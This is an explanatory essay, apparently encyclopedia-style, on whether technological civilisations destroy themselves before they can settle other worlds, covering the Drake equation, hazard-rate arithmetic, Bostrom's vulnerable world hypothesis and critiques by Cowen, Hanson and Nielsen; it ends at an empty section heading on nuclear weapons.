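# Whether technological civilisations destroy themselves before they can spread

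## The argument and the arithmetic of survival

Some astronomers and philosophers have argued that technologically advanced civilisations tend to destroy themselves before they can settle other worlds. The idea grew out of the atomic bomb and the search for radio signals from other stars. People apply it to humanity as a warning about the next few centuries, and to hypothetical civilisations elsewhere as an explanation of the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between the number of places where civilisations could arise and the absence of any sign of them. The explanation requires a much stronger claim than the warning, because the idea must hold for almost all civilisations rather than for humanity alone.

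The argument has four premises:

1. Destructive capability gets cheaper and spreads.
2. Defence does not keep up.
3. Someone uses the capability.
4. Expansion comes too late or does not protect.

Expansion here means founding settlements beyond the home planet that could survive and grow without it, so a base that needs supplies from Earth does not count.

Premise 1 is true only if some technology can end a civilisation, not just kill a great many people, and no lasting barrier (such as rare materials, huge factories or skills that take decades to learn) keeps it in a few hands. Writers often say that destruction is getting "easier", which can mean that a technology arrives sooner, costs less or needs fewer people. Earlier arrival leaves less time for expansion. Lower cost lets poorer states and organisations acquire the technology. Needing fewer people makes an attack possible without wide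 agreement. A project with thousands of staff goes ahead only if thousands of people cooperate, and few groups of that size want to die, but a lone attacker has nobody to persuade.

Knowledge of how to design nuclear weapons has spread much further than the power to use them at scale. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, noted that the designs are comparatively well known, yet counted only about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, who could end civilisation with such weapons.

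Premise 2 concerns the offence-defence balance, meaning how much an attacker must spend to do a given harm compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. Sotos, a physician, calls it a truism that defensive technology generally lags behind offensive technology. That may be true, but the lag must also last long enough for somebody to exploit it, or recur with each new weapon. Defenders who are always a year behind will do fine if nobody uses a new weapon in its first year. Defence also includes prevention, such as inspections that stop an attacker from getting a weapon.

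Premise 3 requires that fear of retaliation and ordinary self-interest eventually fail to restrain at least one holder. Malice is not necessary, since an accident or a misread warning would be enough. Premise 4 could be true because the danger arrives before settlements can be built, or because it follows the settlers. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, thought that if even a small, technologically capable part of humanity became self-sufficient in space, civilisation's lifetime could approach billions of years. He had natural catastrophes such as comet impacts in mind, though, and these would not travel with the settlers.

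### From the atomic bomb to the Drake equation

The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave an early and remarkably complete version of the argument in the House of Lords on 28 November 1945 (Hansard, 1945). He took it as certain that the atomic bomb would quickly become "much more destructive and very much cheaper to produce". He expected the Soviet Union to have equally good bombs within a few years, and thought a far more violent hydrogen fusion weapon would probably follow. He asked whether a scientific society could continue to exist or must "inevitably bring itself to destruction".

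Premise 1 is there in plain words. Viscount Maugham, who spoke next, supplied premise 2: no scientist of authority had hinted at any answer to the bomb except reprisal. On premise 3, another peer had already recalled that men in old Texas saloons were polite because everyone was armed and quick on the draw. He wondered whether nuclear-armed nations might behave the same way, but judged that too big a risk to take. Russell saw no use in paper prohibitions, which nobody could enforce. He wanted an international body strong enough to fight a great power and to be the only holder of the bomb, and he believed such a body, once it existed, would sustain itself.

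He saw the danger in war between states, not in individuals, and he did not mention leaving Earth. The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* nonetheless treats the speech as arguably an early expression of that hypothesis, which Nick Bostrom later proposed. It holds that at some level of technology civilisation is almost certain to be devastated unless extraordinary precautions prevent it.

Astronomers took up the question in 1961, when the German radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner published a paper in *Science* on the prospects of hearing from other worlds. TIME summarised it for the public. He argued that planets fit for life might be fairly common, but that their technological societies might last only a few thousand years, so two of them would seldom exist at the same time. War fought with scientific weapons would end some, and others would decay through the soft life that technology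 made possible. He thought humanity was approaching its own crisis, and that its best hope was to listen for advice from a civilisation that had survived one.

In November of the same year the American astronomer Frank Drake brought to a small conference a formula for the number of civilisations that might be available to talk to. Sagan (1963), in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, went through it term by term. The number N of communicating civilisations in the galaxy is

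N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R* is the rate at which stars form, fp the fraction of stars with planets, and ne the number of suitable planets in each system. The term fl is the fraction of those planets on which life arises, fi the fraction of those on which life becomes intelligent, and fc the fraction of those on which intelligent beings build an advanced technical civilisation. L is the average lifetime of such a civilisation. Sagan set R* at ten stars a year, fp, ne and fl at 1, and fi and fc at a tenth each. The terms before L then multiply to a tenth per year, so N is L divided by ten.

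The number of civilisations in the galaxy depends heavily on L, the average lifetime of a communicating civilisation. Sagan saw two extremes, in which a civilisation either destroys itself within about a century of being able to communicate or learns to live with itself and lasts for more than a hundred million years. On his figures, the galaxy holds fewer than ten civilisations in the first case and more than ten million in the second. He thought von Hoerner too gloomy. He considered it reasonable that at least a few per cent of civilisations avoid every disaster, so he settled on an average lifetime of ten million years, which gives a million civilisations.

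Sagan's optimistic total is compatible with most civilisations destroying themselves, because L is a mean lifetime and a few very long-lived civilisations can greatly raise it. If 99 civilisations in 100 died within a century and the remaining one lasted a billion years, the average would still be ten million years. Self-destruction can therefore explain an empty sky only if almost no civilisations escape it.

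In 1966 Sagan and the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii published *Intelligent Life in the Universe*. Sotos credits von Hoerner, Shklovskii and Sagan with the conclusion that the equation's precision depends mainly on L, because L was uncertain over several orders of magnitude. L is still that uncertain, and estimates of it have followed people's moods too closely. *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021) recounts that when nuclear war was on everyone's mind, an L of 100 years was easy to imagine, and von Hoerner and others expected as many as 99% of civilisations to destroy themselves before making contact. For that reason, Shklovskii later gave up on the search. Dick attributes his change of mind partly to political events in the Soviet Union, and remarks that L is hardly an objective parameter even for a single individual.

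*Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) uses the lack of detected civilisations to estimate an upper limit on L. It makes optimistic assumptions about how often intelligent life appears and requires that the expected number of civilisations alive at one time be no more than one, which gives a limit of roughly 5,000 years. The limit depends on those assumptions, because if intelligence hardly ever arises, an empty sky is compatible with any lifetime.

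### What "destroy" means

These authors were writing about more than one kind of event. Extinction is the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even with billions of people still alive. Collapse is the loss of technological civilisation with survivors, who may or may not rebuild. Whether a collapse is also an existential catastrophe depends on what the survivors manage to do afterwards.

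In a single speech, Russell said at one point that mankind "will drop out" altogether and at another that the bombs would leave "mere remnants", people in outlying districts who are too unscientific to make such weapons. In TIME's account, von Hoerner allowed for planets that lose all life and for others that lose only the higher forms, where new civilisations later evolve. For Sotos, a civilisation ends when it can no longer communicate across interstellar space, which could happen with most of its people still alive.

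Collapse is much easier to bring about than extinction, and it may not be final. Dick thought it unduly pessimistic to suppose that a man-made catastrophe could wipe out civilisation entirely. He expected some corner of it to survive even a nuclear world war robustly enough that technology would not have to start from scratch, but he offered no calculation to support this judgement. *The Case for Technosignatures* (2022) also suggests that humanity might recover from anything short of extinction, but adds that survivors could lose so much of their knowledge, infrastructure and resources that large-scale technology never returns. An earlier civilisation may also have used up the easily reached resources.

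A single lifetime is also a poor measure for a civilisation that can collapse and recover. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) points out that a civilisation that persists for a thousand years may spend much of that time dormant or rebuilding. A collapse followed by recovery delays expansion into space. It would prevent expansion permanently only if it kept happening or left too little to build spacecraft with.

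Claims about the end of civilisation regularly turn into claims about human extinction, or about any man-made catastrophe. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote in *Our Final Century* that the odds were no better than even that "our present civilisation on earth" would last to the end of the century (quoted in Tickell's review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*). His newspaper article *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Rees, 2003) also described a threat to "our civilisation". But the book's own subtitle referred to a "50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival", and the interviewer in the Open University's *Surviving the 21st Century* said Rees had given the human race a 50% chance of surviving the century. DNA India (2011) reported that the world was likely to end in 90 years, and in the same sentence gave civilisation an even chance of reaching 2100 without a man-made catastrophe.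 That last estimate would count as failure even a catastrophe from which everybody eventually recovered.

In 2016 Slashdot's *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely* repeated a claim from *The Atlantic* that a foundation's annual report had estimated the risk of human extinction at 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over a century. The figure was an assumption that economists had made for their model in the Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change. The report's writers acknowledged this, and *The Atlantic* corrected its article.

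### The survival formula

The step from 0.1% a year to 9.5% a century was correct, at least, and it shows how survival arithmetic works. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that the catastrophe in question happens, given that it has not happened yet. At 0.1% a year, a civilisation has a 99.9% chance of getting through one year, 0.999 × 0.999 of getting through two, and 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times of getting through a century. For small hazards this product is almost exactly

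S(t) = exp(−ht)

where S(t) is the chance of surviving t years and exp is the exponential function. For h = 0.001:

| Years | ht | Chance of survival | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 700 | 0.7 | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

An annual risk of one in a thousand does not make destruction certain within a thousand years, because a civilisation can be destroyed only once and some of the later risk falls on civilisations that are already gone. If all civilisations face the same constant annual risk h, their mean lifetime is 1/h, which is L in the Drake equation. Here the mean is 1,000 years, and half of the civilisations are destroyed within 693 years.

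Von Hoerner (1973), in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, applied the same reasoning to war. He supposed that weapon systems go out of date about every seven years and that each changeover carries a 10% chance of war. On those figures, war becomes more likely than not after about 46 years. The 10% was only an illustration, but any constant risk per changeover, however small, makes war likely eventually if the changeovers never stop.

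A constant hazard is a strong assumption, and under premises 1 and 2 the hazard instead rises. *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2020) describes a simulation of the galaxy with a fixed chance of self-annihilation in every million-year step, and gives no estimate of that chance. A million-year step is too long to show how the hazard changes for a species whose dangerous technology is decades old.

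When the hazard changes, the exponent becomes the sum of the hazards in every year so far:

S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₜ

A civilisation's chance of surviving a given period depends only on its total hazard, which is the sum of the annual hazard rates (or the integral, if the rate varies continuously). A hazard of 1% a year for a century, 0.1% a year for a millennium or one in a million a year for a million years adds up to 1, which leaves a 37% chance of survival. To keep the chance above 90%, the total must stay below about 0.1, however long the period.

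If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every 50 years, half of all civilisations are gone after about 170 years, compared with 693 years if it stays constant. If it instead halves every century, the cumulative hazard never gets past about 0.14, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 87%. With the same halving but a start at 1% a year, that chance drops to 24%, with nearly all the losses in the first few centuries.

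A falling hazard does not always allow a civilisation to survive indefinitely. If the hazard is 0.1 divided by (100 + t), it also starts at 0.1% a year and declines for ever, but so slowly that its sum grows without limit and the chance of survival shrinks towards zero. Survival is 79% after a thousand years, 40% after a million and 20% after a billion. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) presents a model in which civilisations that reach 1,000 years face a roughly constant hazard from external events, and those that reach 10,000 face a hazard that declines with age. The dates are illustrative, but the model shows how one average lifetime can cover both the many civilisations that die young and the few that last much longer.

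Not knowing the hazard has a similar effect. If h is equally likely to be zero or 0.2% a year, its average is 0.1%, but the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 50%. If h were known to be 0.1% a year, that chance would be less than one in 20,000.

If a civilisation needs T years to establish settlements that protect it, its chance of surviving that long is exp(−H(T)), where H(T) is the sum of the annual hazards over those years. With a constant hazard of 0.1% a year and T at 200 years, the chance is 82%, so most civilisations survive that long. For only one in a thousand to do so, H(T) must reach about 7, which means an average hazard of 3.5% a year if settlement takes two centuries, or 0.7% a year if it takes ten.

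## Cheap nuclear weapons as a thought experiment

The survival formula does not explain why the hazard would be as high as the argument requires. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) offers a reason in a thought experiment about nuclear weapons that almost anybody could make. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, and it cannot put a ball back.

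### Bombs from glass, metal and a battery

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction while on a walk in September 1933. Physicists later found that a bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that making either takes a huge and expensive effort. Bostrom imagines a world in which sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass would have been enough to make a bomb.

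In this version of history, Szilard sees at once that he must keep the discovery secret. If he asks other physicists to stop publishing without saying why, few will listen, but if he tells them why, the secret spreads. Perhaps he and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories. Physicists barred from their field would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the discovery independently.

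Governments could instead try to control the materials. Civilisation needs metal, but a government could outlaw glass and seize batteries, although pieces of glass would remain in the landscape for a long time. Meanwhile, some people would blow up cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under police raids, paid informants and summary executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has collapsed so far that nobody can build a bomb.

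Even that would not remove the danger for good, because the survivors would remember how the bomb worked, or their descendants would rediscover it, and they could build it again once they could make sheet glass and generate current. Such a civilisation could collapse repeatedly without becoming able to settle another planet, so an easily made bomb might permanently prevent expansion without killing everybody.

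Civilisation could fall even if the bomb were not quite this easy to make, but the less damage one attack does, the easier an attack must be. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably escape. If the same five people could release a disease that kills billions with a year's work, he expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years, since only one group would have to succeed. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

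### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, he proposes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

That condition has three parts. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

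Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, 15% is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the influenza pandemic of 1918. It is still far from extinction, and might not even amount to collapse. Bostrom chose this threshold because he wanted to know what would justify drastic changes in government, and he mentions a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe. Someone can therefore accept the main version and still doubt that technology stops civilisations from spreading. Bostrom considers even the main version an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

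Easy nuclear bombs are Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, will almost certainly devastate it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If 8,000 people each destroyed a city within a year, about one city would be destroyed every hour.

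The other types do not depend on destructive power becoming cheap. In Type-2a, a few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so whichever superpower strikes first survives largely unharmed. Fear of the other side would then be reason enough for each to attack. This is close to the danger Russell saw in 1945.

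In a Type-2b vulnerability, great numbers of people each do a little damage for a small gain. Bostrom's example is a planet that warms by 15 or 20 degrees from the same emissions that would warm ours by three. He suspects that half the world's population would take part in a ruinous practice to save even 1% of their income.

Type-0 is an accident that nobody foresaw. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations correctly showed that it would not. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

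### Surveillance and world government

The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed, because the world could leave the default condition. Bostrom sees little hope in stopping technological development. He argues that this would require inventive activity to end nearly everywhere, and that the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he favours slowing particular lines of research, such as laser enrichment of uranium.

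He also doubts that making people kinder would help much. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to cause a catastrophe, and that every order of magnitude is about equally likely. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone alive. The range from a million to eight billion spans about 3.9 orders of magnitude, and halving the residual shifts it by only 0.3 of one, so it would change the outcome in about 8% of cases.

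That leaves two remedies, and some vulnerabilities would require both. The first is preventive policing good enough to stop any individual or small group, including people whom no punishment deters. Bostrom illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings in real time, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. He estimates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

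The second remedy is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons not to. A global authority could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check, or keep an arsenal itself, much as Russell had proposed. Policing would also need global governance behind it, because if one release of a disease could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everybody else.

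Waiting until a black ball appears to build a surveillance system may not work, because the system would take many years to build and a blogger might explain how to misuse a laboratory's result within days of its publication. Decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited disarmament, although everyone accepted that the threat was real.

Bostrom concedes that the remedies are dangerous. Surveillance could help despots put down rebellions and let an intolerant majority crush unpopular beliefs. A bad ideology that captured a world government might never lose power, because no rival state would be left to show a better way. Such a permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so a remedy for one might cause another. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use the system, but he accepts that the risk and the difficulty are real.

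Bostrom says almost nothing more about the drawbacks because he considers them already well known. In a 2018 blog post on the paper, the economist Robin Hanson objected that if Bostrom looks for overlooked benefits of stronger government, somebody should look for overlooked harms too. Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law", a legal maxim against writing rules with extreme cases in mind. Unlikely disasters can also be an argument for less government, and nobody has a good way to weigh these against those that stronger government might prevent.

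The economist Tyler Cowen identified one such harm in *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018). He said that surveillance tends to corrupt rulers and makes power a bigger prize, so a country might have less street unrest but be more prone to coups. He accepted that surveillance had quite possibly prevented some attacks since 11 September 2001. He also said that it is hard enough to keep the European Union together, and he expected attempts to go further, towards world government, to create conflict.

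Readers disagree about whether Bostrom was recommending worldwide surveillance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, treats it as his plan, and readers replied that he had only analysed it. Each side has a point, since he wrote that a general capacity to deal with inventions like the easy bomb would require real-time worldwide surveillance, but declined to say whether that would be desirable overall.

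The essay's more useful objection is that protection can be cheap too. Vaccines at $1 a dose or masks at 50 cents might stop a virus that costs an attacker $5 per infection. One reader answered that if masks were enough, the virus would not have been a black ball. That is correct, but then the need for surveillance follows largely from how Bostrom defines a Type-1 vulnerability. The thought experiment cannot show whether any real technology meets that definition.

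### What survival so far can show

Bostrom says that humanity has avoided black balls because "we have just been lucky", rather than through care or wisdom. This is certainly true of the easy bomb, since no policy of Szilard's day would have saved the world if glass and a battery had been enough to make one. It is less clear that luck explains the whole record, because the urn may contain no black balls, in which case avoiding them took no luck.

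If each major invention has the same chance of being black, twenty safe draws in a row would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as about 14% per draw. A thousand safe draws would lower that limit to 0.3%. How reassuring the record is therefore depends on which inventions count. Better ploughs and bicycles probably should not, and if only inventions that release some great new force of nature count, there have been few draws.

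The draws also differ from one another. Bostrom calls the urn "highly tubular" because some technologies can come only after others, and no society will have both jet planes and flint axes. Future inventions will draw on greater knowledge and power than past ones, so a run of safe inventions so far is weak evidence about those still to come.

The record is also biased, because survivors will never find an invention in their past that wiped everyone out, even if most civilisations die of one. This bias is much weaker for smaller disasters. If a catastrophe had killed 15% of humanity, the other 85% could have recorded it, and no invention has caused a catastrophe on that scale. This is evidence that the technologies people already have do not devastate civilisation quickly and by default. Cowen warns against relying on it too heavily. Many strategists after 1945 expected another nuclear war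 soon, and he thinks they may have been right about the odds and the world got lucky.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen examines a related argument about ice-nine, the substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes any water it touches. The argument is that if ice-nine could form easily, it would have formed by chance during the Earth's history, and nobody would be here. Nielsen replies that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only a minute fraction of the arrangements have occurred by chance in billions of years, and that someone who understood water well would not search at random. New weapons usually come from directed search, so the absence of a danger in nature is weak evidence that scientists will not find it.

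He also sketched a planet whose inhabitants would have no reason to suspect that their world was vulnerable. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, so nobody there has ever seen one. Its sand consists of magnesium grains with a very thin coating of inert magnesium oxide. Then a chemist produces a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium burns hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide, which releases more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the sand and consumes everything in its path. Nielsen has done only basic checks of the chemistry, but if it works, the inhabitants would have been safe only because they didn't know how to start such a fire.

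Something similar happened on Earth. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, but he was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen finds this understandable, since bringing two lumps of inert metal together very fast does not sound like a way to destroy a city. Such examples show that a black ball could exist without anyone suspecting it. They don't indicate how likely one is, and Nielsen presents them only as grounds for caution.

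### Cowen's ticking clock

Cowen argues that, even without a surprise discovery, the ability to control a great deal of energy also brings powerful weapons and eventually makes them available to many people. He told Wiblin that he worried most about the same destructive power becoming cheaper and more portable. Better batteries, which he welcomes on the whole, might one day power a weapon that a disturbed person could carry on their back.

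He also argues that a major war will come eventually, even though the chance in any year may be small and even falling, as the psychologist Steven Pinker has argued. In *Tyler Cowen*, a 2020 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cowen said that Pinker's data fit at least as well with a pattern in which major wars become rarer but each is worse than the last. He asked what would happen when a nuclear weapon costs $50,000, and complained that Pinker had given him no decent answer.

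Cowen did not say where the $50,000 came from. Nielsen reached the same figure by calculating roughly what it would cost to buy the energy of a one-kiloton explosion as electricity. A kiloton is about 4.2 trillion joules, or 1.2 million kilowatt-hours, which at five cents each comes to nearly $60,000. The energy is therefore cheap, and the expense is in producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Nuclear weapons could fall to Cowen's price only if somebody found a far easier way to make or obtain these materials, which would be much like the discovery in Bostrom's story.

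Cowen asked Nielsen this question in Conversations with Tyler's *Michael Nielsen on Collaboration, Quantum Computing, and Civilization's Fragility* (2024). Nielsen agreed that such a price would be bad news, but said nuclear weapons do not threaten civilisation directly, although enough of them going off could destabilise it. Cowen thought the result might be like the fall of the Roman Empire, or worse. Nielsen expected the international controls on nuclear materials to fail eventually, but not for many decades, and he was more worried about biology and computer security.

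In 2020 Cowen recalled telling a Stanford audience, in a "semi-joking, but also semi-serious fashion", that humanity had another 700 or 800 years. If he meant a median of 750 years, so that civilisation has an even chance of lasting that long, a constant hazard would be 0.693 divided by 750, or about 0.09% a year. If he meant an average of 750 years, it would be 1 divided by 750, or about 0.13% a year.

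In 2018 he had told Wiblin that the chance of disaster within 1,000 years was at least 10%, or about 0.01% a year. At that rate civilisation would have an even chance of lasting some 6,600 years. The figure of 0.09% a year is technically consistent with this, because he said "at least", but it implies a 60% chance of disaster within 1,000 years, which people seldom describe as at least 10%. His offhand estimates therefore differ by a factor of nine, and neither came from a calculation.

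In a third estimate, Cowen put the chance that two countries will each use a nuclear weapon on the other within 30 years at "easily" 5%, or about 0.17% a year. He did not know whether such an exchange would cause a worldwide financial crisis or leave most of the world much as before. If these exchanges were the only way civilisation could collapse, the 750-year figure would imply that slightly more than half of them lead to collapse, and the 10% figure that only about one in sixteen do.

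He used "disaster" to mean a collapse to a much poorer stage, perhaps with violent bands roving the Earth. He said some humans would survive, so people who quote his 700 or 800 years as a forecast of extinction have misread him. Some of the survivors might rebuild.

His figures also leave a good deal of time for expansion. At an annual risk of 0.09%, a civilisation has a 63% chance of lasting another 500 years, though only about one in 10,000 would last 10,000 years if settlements gave no protection. Cowen expects humanity's part of the galaxy to be "wiped out" before people get very far into it. But he also thinks they will mostly stay on Earth anyway, because space is vast and hostile and offers little economic reason to go.

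Cowen has his own thought experiment about premise 3, that someone will use the capability. He imagines that anyone could destroy a city of their choice by willing it continuously for five minutes, and asks how long it would be before somebody did. He doesn't think anybody knows, but he thinks nobody should be optimistic.

The question removes everything that gets in an attacker's way, and Cowen is more hopeful about the real world. After the attacks of 2001, he said, one might have expected terrorists to slip into the United States, buy guns and attack a shopping mall every few weeks. They didn't, even though it was clearly possible. An attacker must be competent, strongly motivated and mentally coherent, and must have a base to work from, and such people seem to be rare. Wiblin answered that technology keeps reducing how many people and how much expertise an attack requires. If he is right,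 the rarity of capable terrorists protects people less with each decade, and people could try to measure how fast that protection weakens.

### Is destroying cheaper than building?

Patel put to Cowen an argument he had heard from the physicist David Deutsch. People in free and open societies innovate faster than people in closed ones, so they will find ways to stop the enemies of civilisation faster than those enemies find ways to kill everyone. Cowen said this was possibly true, but that "the cost of destruction is so much lower than the cost of building". He added that destruction might come from an unbalanced general, an insane president or a mistaken warning of incoming missiles, rather than from a totalitarian power with better bombs.

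Generals and presidents already control arsenals that their states have paid for, and they would be just as dangerous if nuclear weapons never became cheaper. The remark about them therefore does not depend on cost, but it is still a good reply to Deutsch, because a country's lead in innovation over its enemies does not protect it from its own president.

A house takes months to build and an hour to burn down. In *On the Prospects of Longtermism*, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2024) argue more broadly that harming is easier in practice than benefiting. They accept that people sometimes help others for its own sake and rarely harm others for its own sake, which some take as grounds for optimism about the distant future. But because harming is easier, they argue, accidental effects are more likely to be bad than good, and people who are only trying to help themselves and those close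 to them will often hurt others.

This gives some support to premise 3, because it means disaster does not require malice. It does not establish premise 2, that defence fails to keep up. A defender usually only has to stop an attack, not rebuild what it would destroy, and a lock costs less than the house it protects. Premise 2 depends on how the cost of ending a civilisation compares with the cost of preventing that, and we can infer little about either from the cost of harming one person.

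Suppose that a $50,000 bomb kills 100,000 people, which comes to 50 cents a death. If every bomb killed as many, killing eight billion people would take 80,000 bombs and $4 billion. In practice the cost per death would rise steeply, because the first bombs would hit the most crowded targets and later ones would fall on small towns and farmland, where each would kill far fewer people. People would also leave the cities after the first few explosions, and governments would hunt for the bombers. An attacker who wanted only to cause a collapse could stop much sooner, so cheap bombs threaten civilisation more than the survival of the species.

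The exception is a weapon that spreads by itself. An attacker who releases a contagious disease does not need more resources for each additional victim. This explains why five people working for a year are so much more dangerous in Bostrom's disease example than in his small-bomb example.

Defenders can also afford to spend more than attackers. If preventing an attack costs 100 times as much as carrying one out, a society with 10,000 times the attackers' money can still pay for it. This is consistent with Deutsch's claim, because open societies are rich as well as inventive. But protection must reach everyone who needs it. A reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* pointed out that discovering a weapon and its antidote on the same day would not make people safe, since some weapons need to work only once in one place while their antidotes must work everywhere all the time. The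 same reader allowed that far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. Even if Deutsch is right about the speed of invention, the world could be destroyed while the antidote was still being made.

### The law of mad science

Hanson doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable. People in the technology industry kept saying that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, aircraft and hacking, but he had seen no data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a lone person could kill no more people than one living 200 or 2,000 years earlier.

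Hanson also quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had plotted an index of weapon lethality. Lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. One of Hanson's readers objected that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build.

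These observations are evidence against premise 1 as a description of a steady historical trend. They are weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument, because his black ball would be a sudden discovery, which past trends may not predict, just as a graph of bomb damage drawn in 1938 would not have predicted Hiroshima.

The best-known statement of the trend is a joke by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, modelled on Moore's law about the number of transistors on a chip. As Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* words it, the "minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world" drops by one point every 18 months. *open problems in the law of mad science*, a post on the EA Forum, takes the idea seriously and notes that it is stronger than Bostrom's hypothesis. Bostrom asks what would happen if nuclear weapons were tiny and cheap, whereas the law implies that they are getting smaller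 and cheaper.

IQ scores average 100, with a standard deviation of 15. If the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world were 160 today and fell by one point every 18 months, about 250,000 of the world's eight billion people would be clever enough to do it now. In 22 and a half years the threshold would be 145, and 11 million people would be clever enough. After 45 years it would be 130, and the number would be about 180 million.

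Intelligence is probably the wrong measure of who could destroy the world. A commenter on the security blog Schneier on Security (2015) thought he could find enough information online to build a nuclear bomb without understanding much physics, but that he could not get the materials. The leaders of the United States and Russia can fire large nuclear arsenals because of the offices they hold, not their intelligence. And if nobody, however intelligent, can yet destroy the world alone, there is no minimum intelligence for doing so that could fall.

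*open problems in the law of mad science* calls the law vague and asks what sets the size and speed of the drop. Its tentative answer is mostly economic growth, in which case lifting people out of poverty would also make the world easier to destroy. The paper finds it implausible that the rate was the same in the time of the medieval scientist Alhazen as in that of Claude Shannon, the twentieth-century founder of information theory.

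Still, the joke makes a claim about a rate, which researchers could test. Nielsen says nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers every technology that people might ever invent. To test the joke's claim, researchers could choose fixed tasks that are harmless in themselves but stand in for the hard parts of a weapon, such as making a safe virus to order. Every few years they would record the least training, money, time and number of people with which anyone completes each task. They could compare these figures with deaths per attacker and per dollar in real attacks, which would supply the series that Hanson asked for.

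A steady fall in all the requirements, across several technologies, would support both the law and premise 1. If the tasks needed less skill every year but just as much money or scarce material, the law would hold for intelligence, but the world would not be much easier to destroy. The researchers would also need to repeat the exercise for defence, because a virus that takes half as much skill to make is no more dangerous if vaccines have improved just as fast.

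## Nuclear weapons after eighty years

Of the technologies that could bring down a civilisation, nuclear weapons are the only one people have lived with for generations. Their record since 1945 bears on all four premises, and some forecasts about the weapons are now old enough to check.

### Why the bomb has stayed expensive

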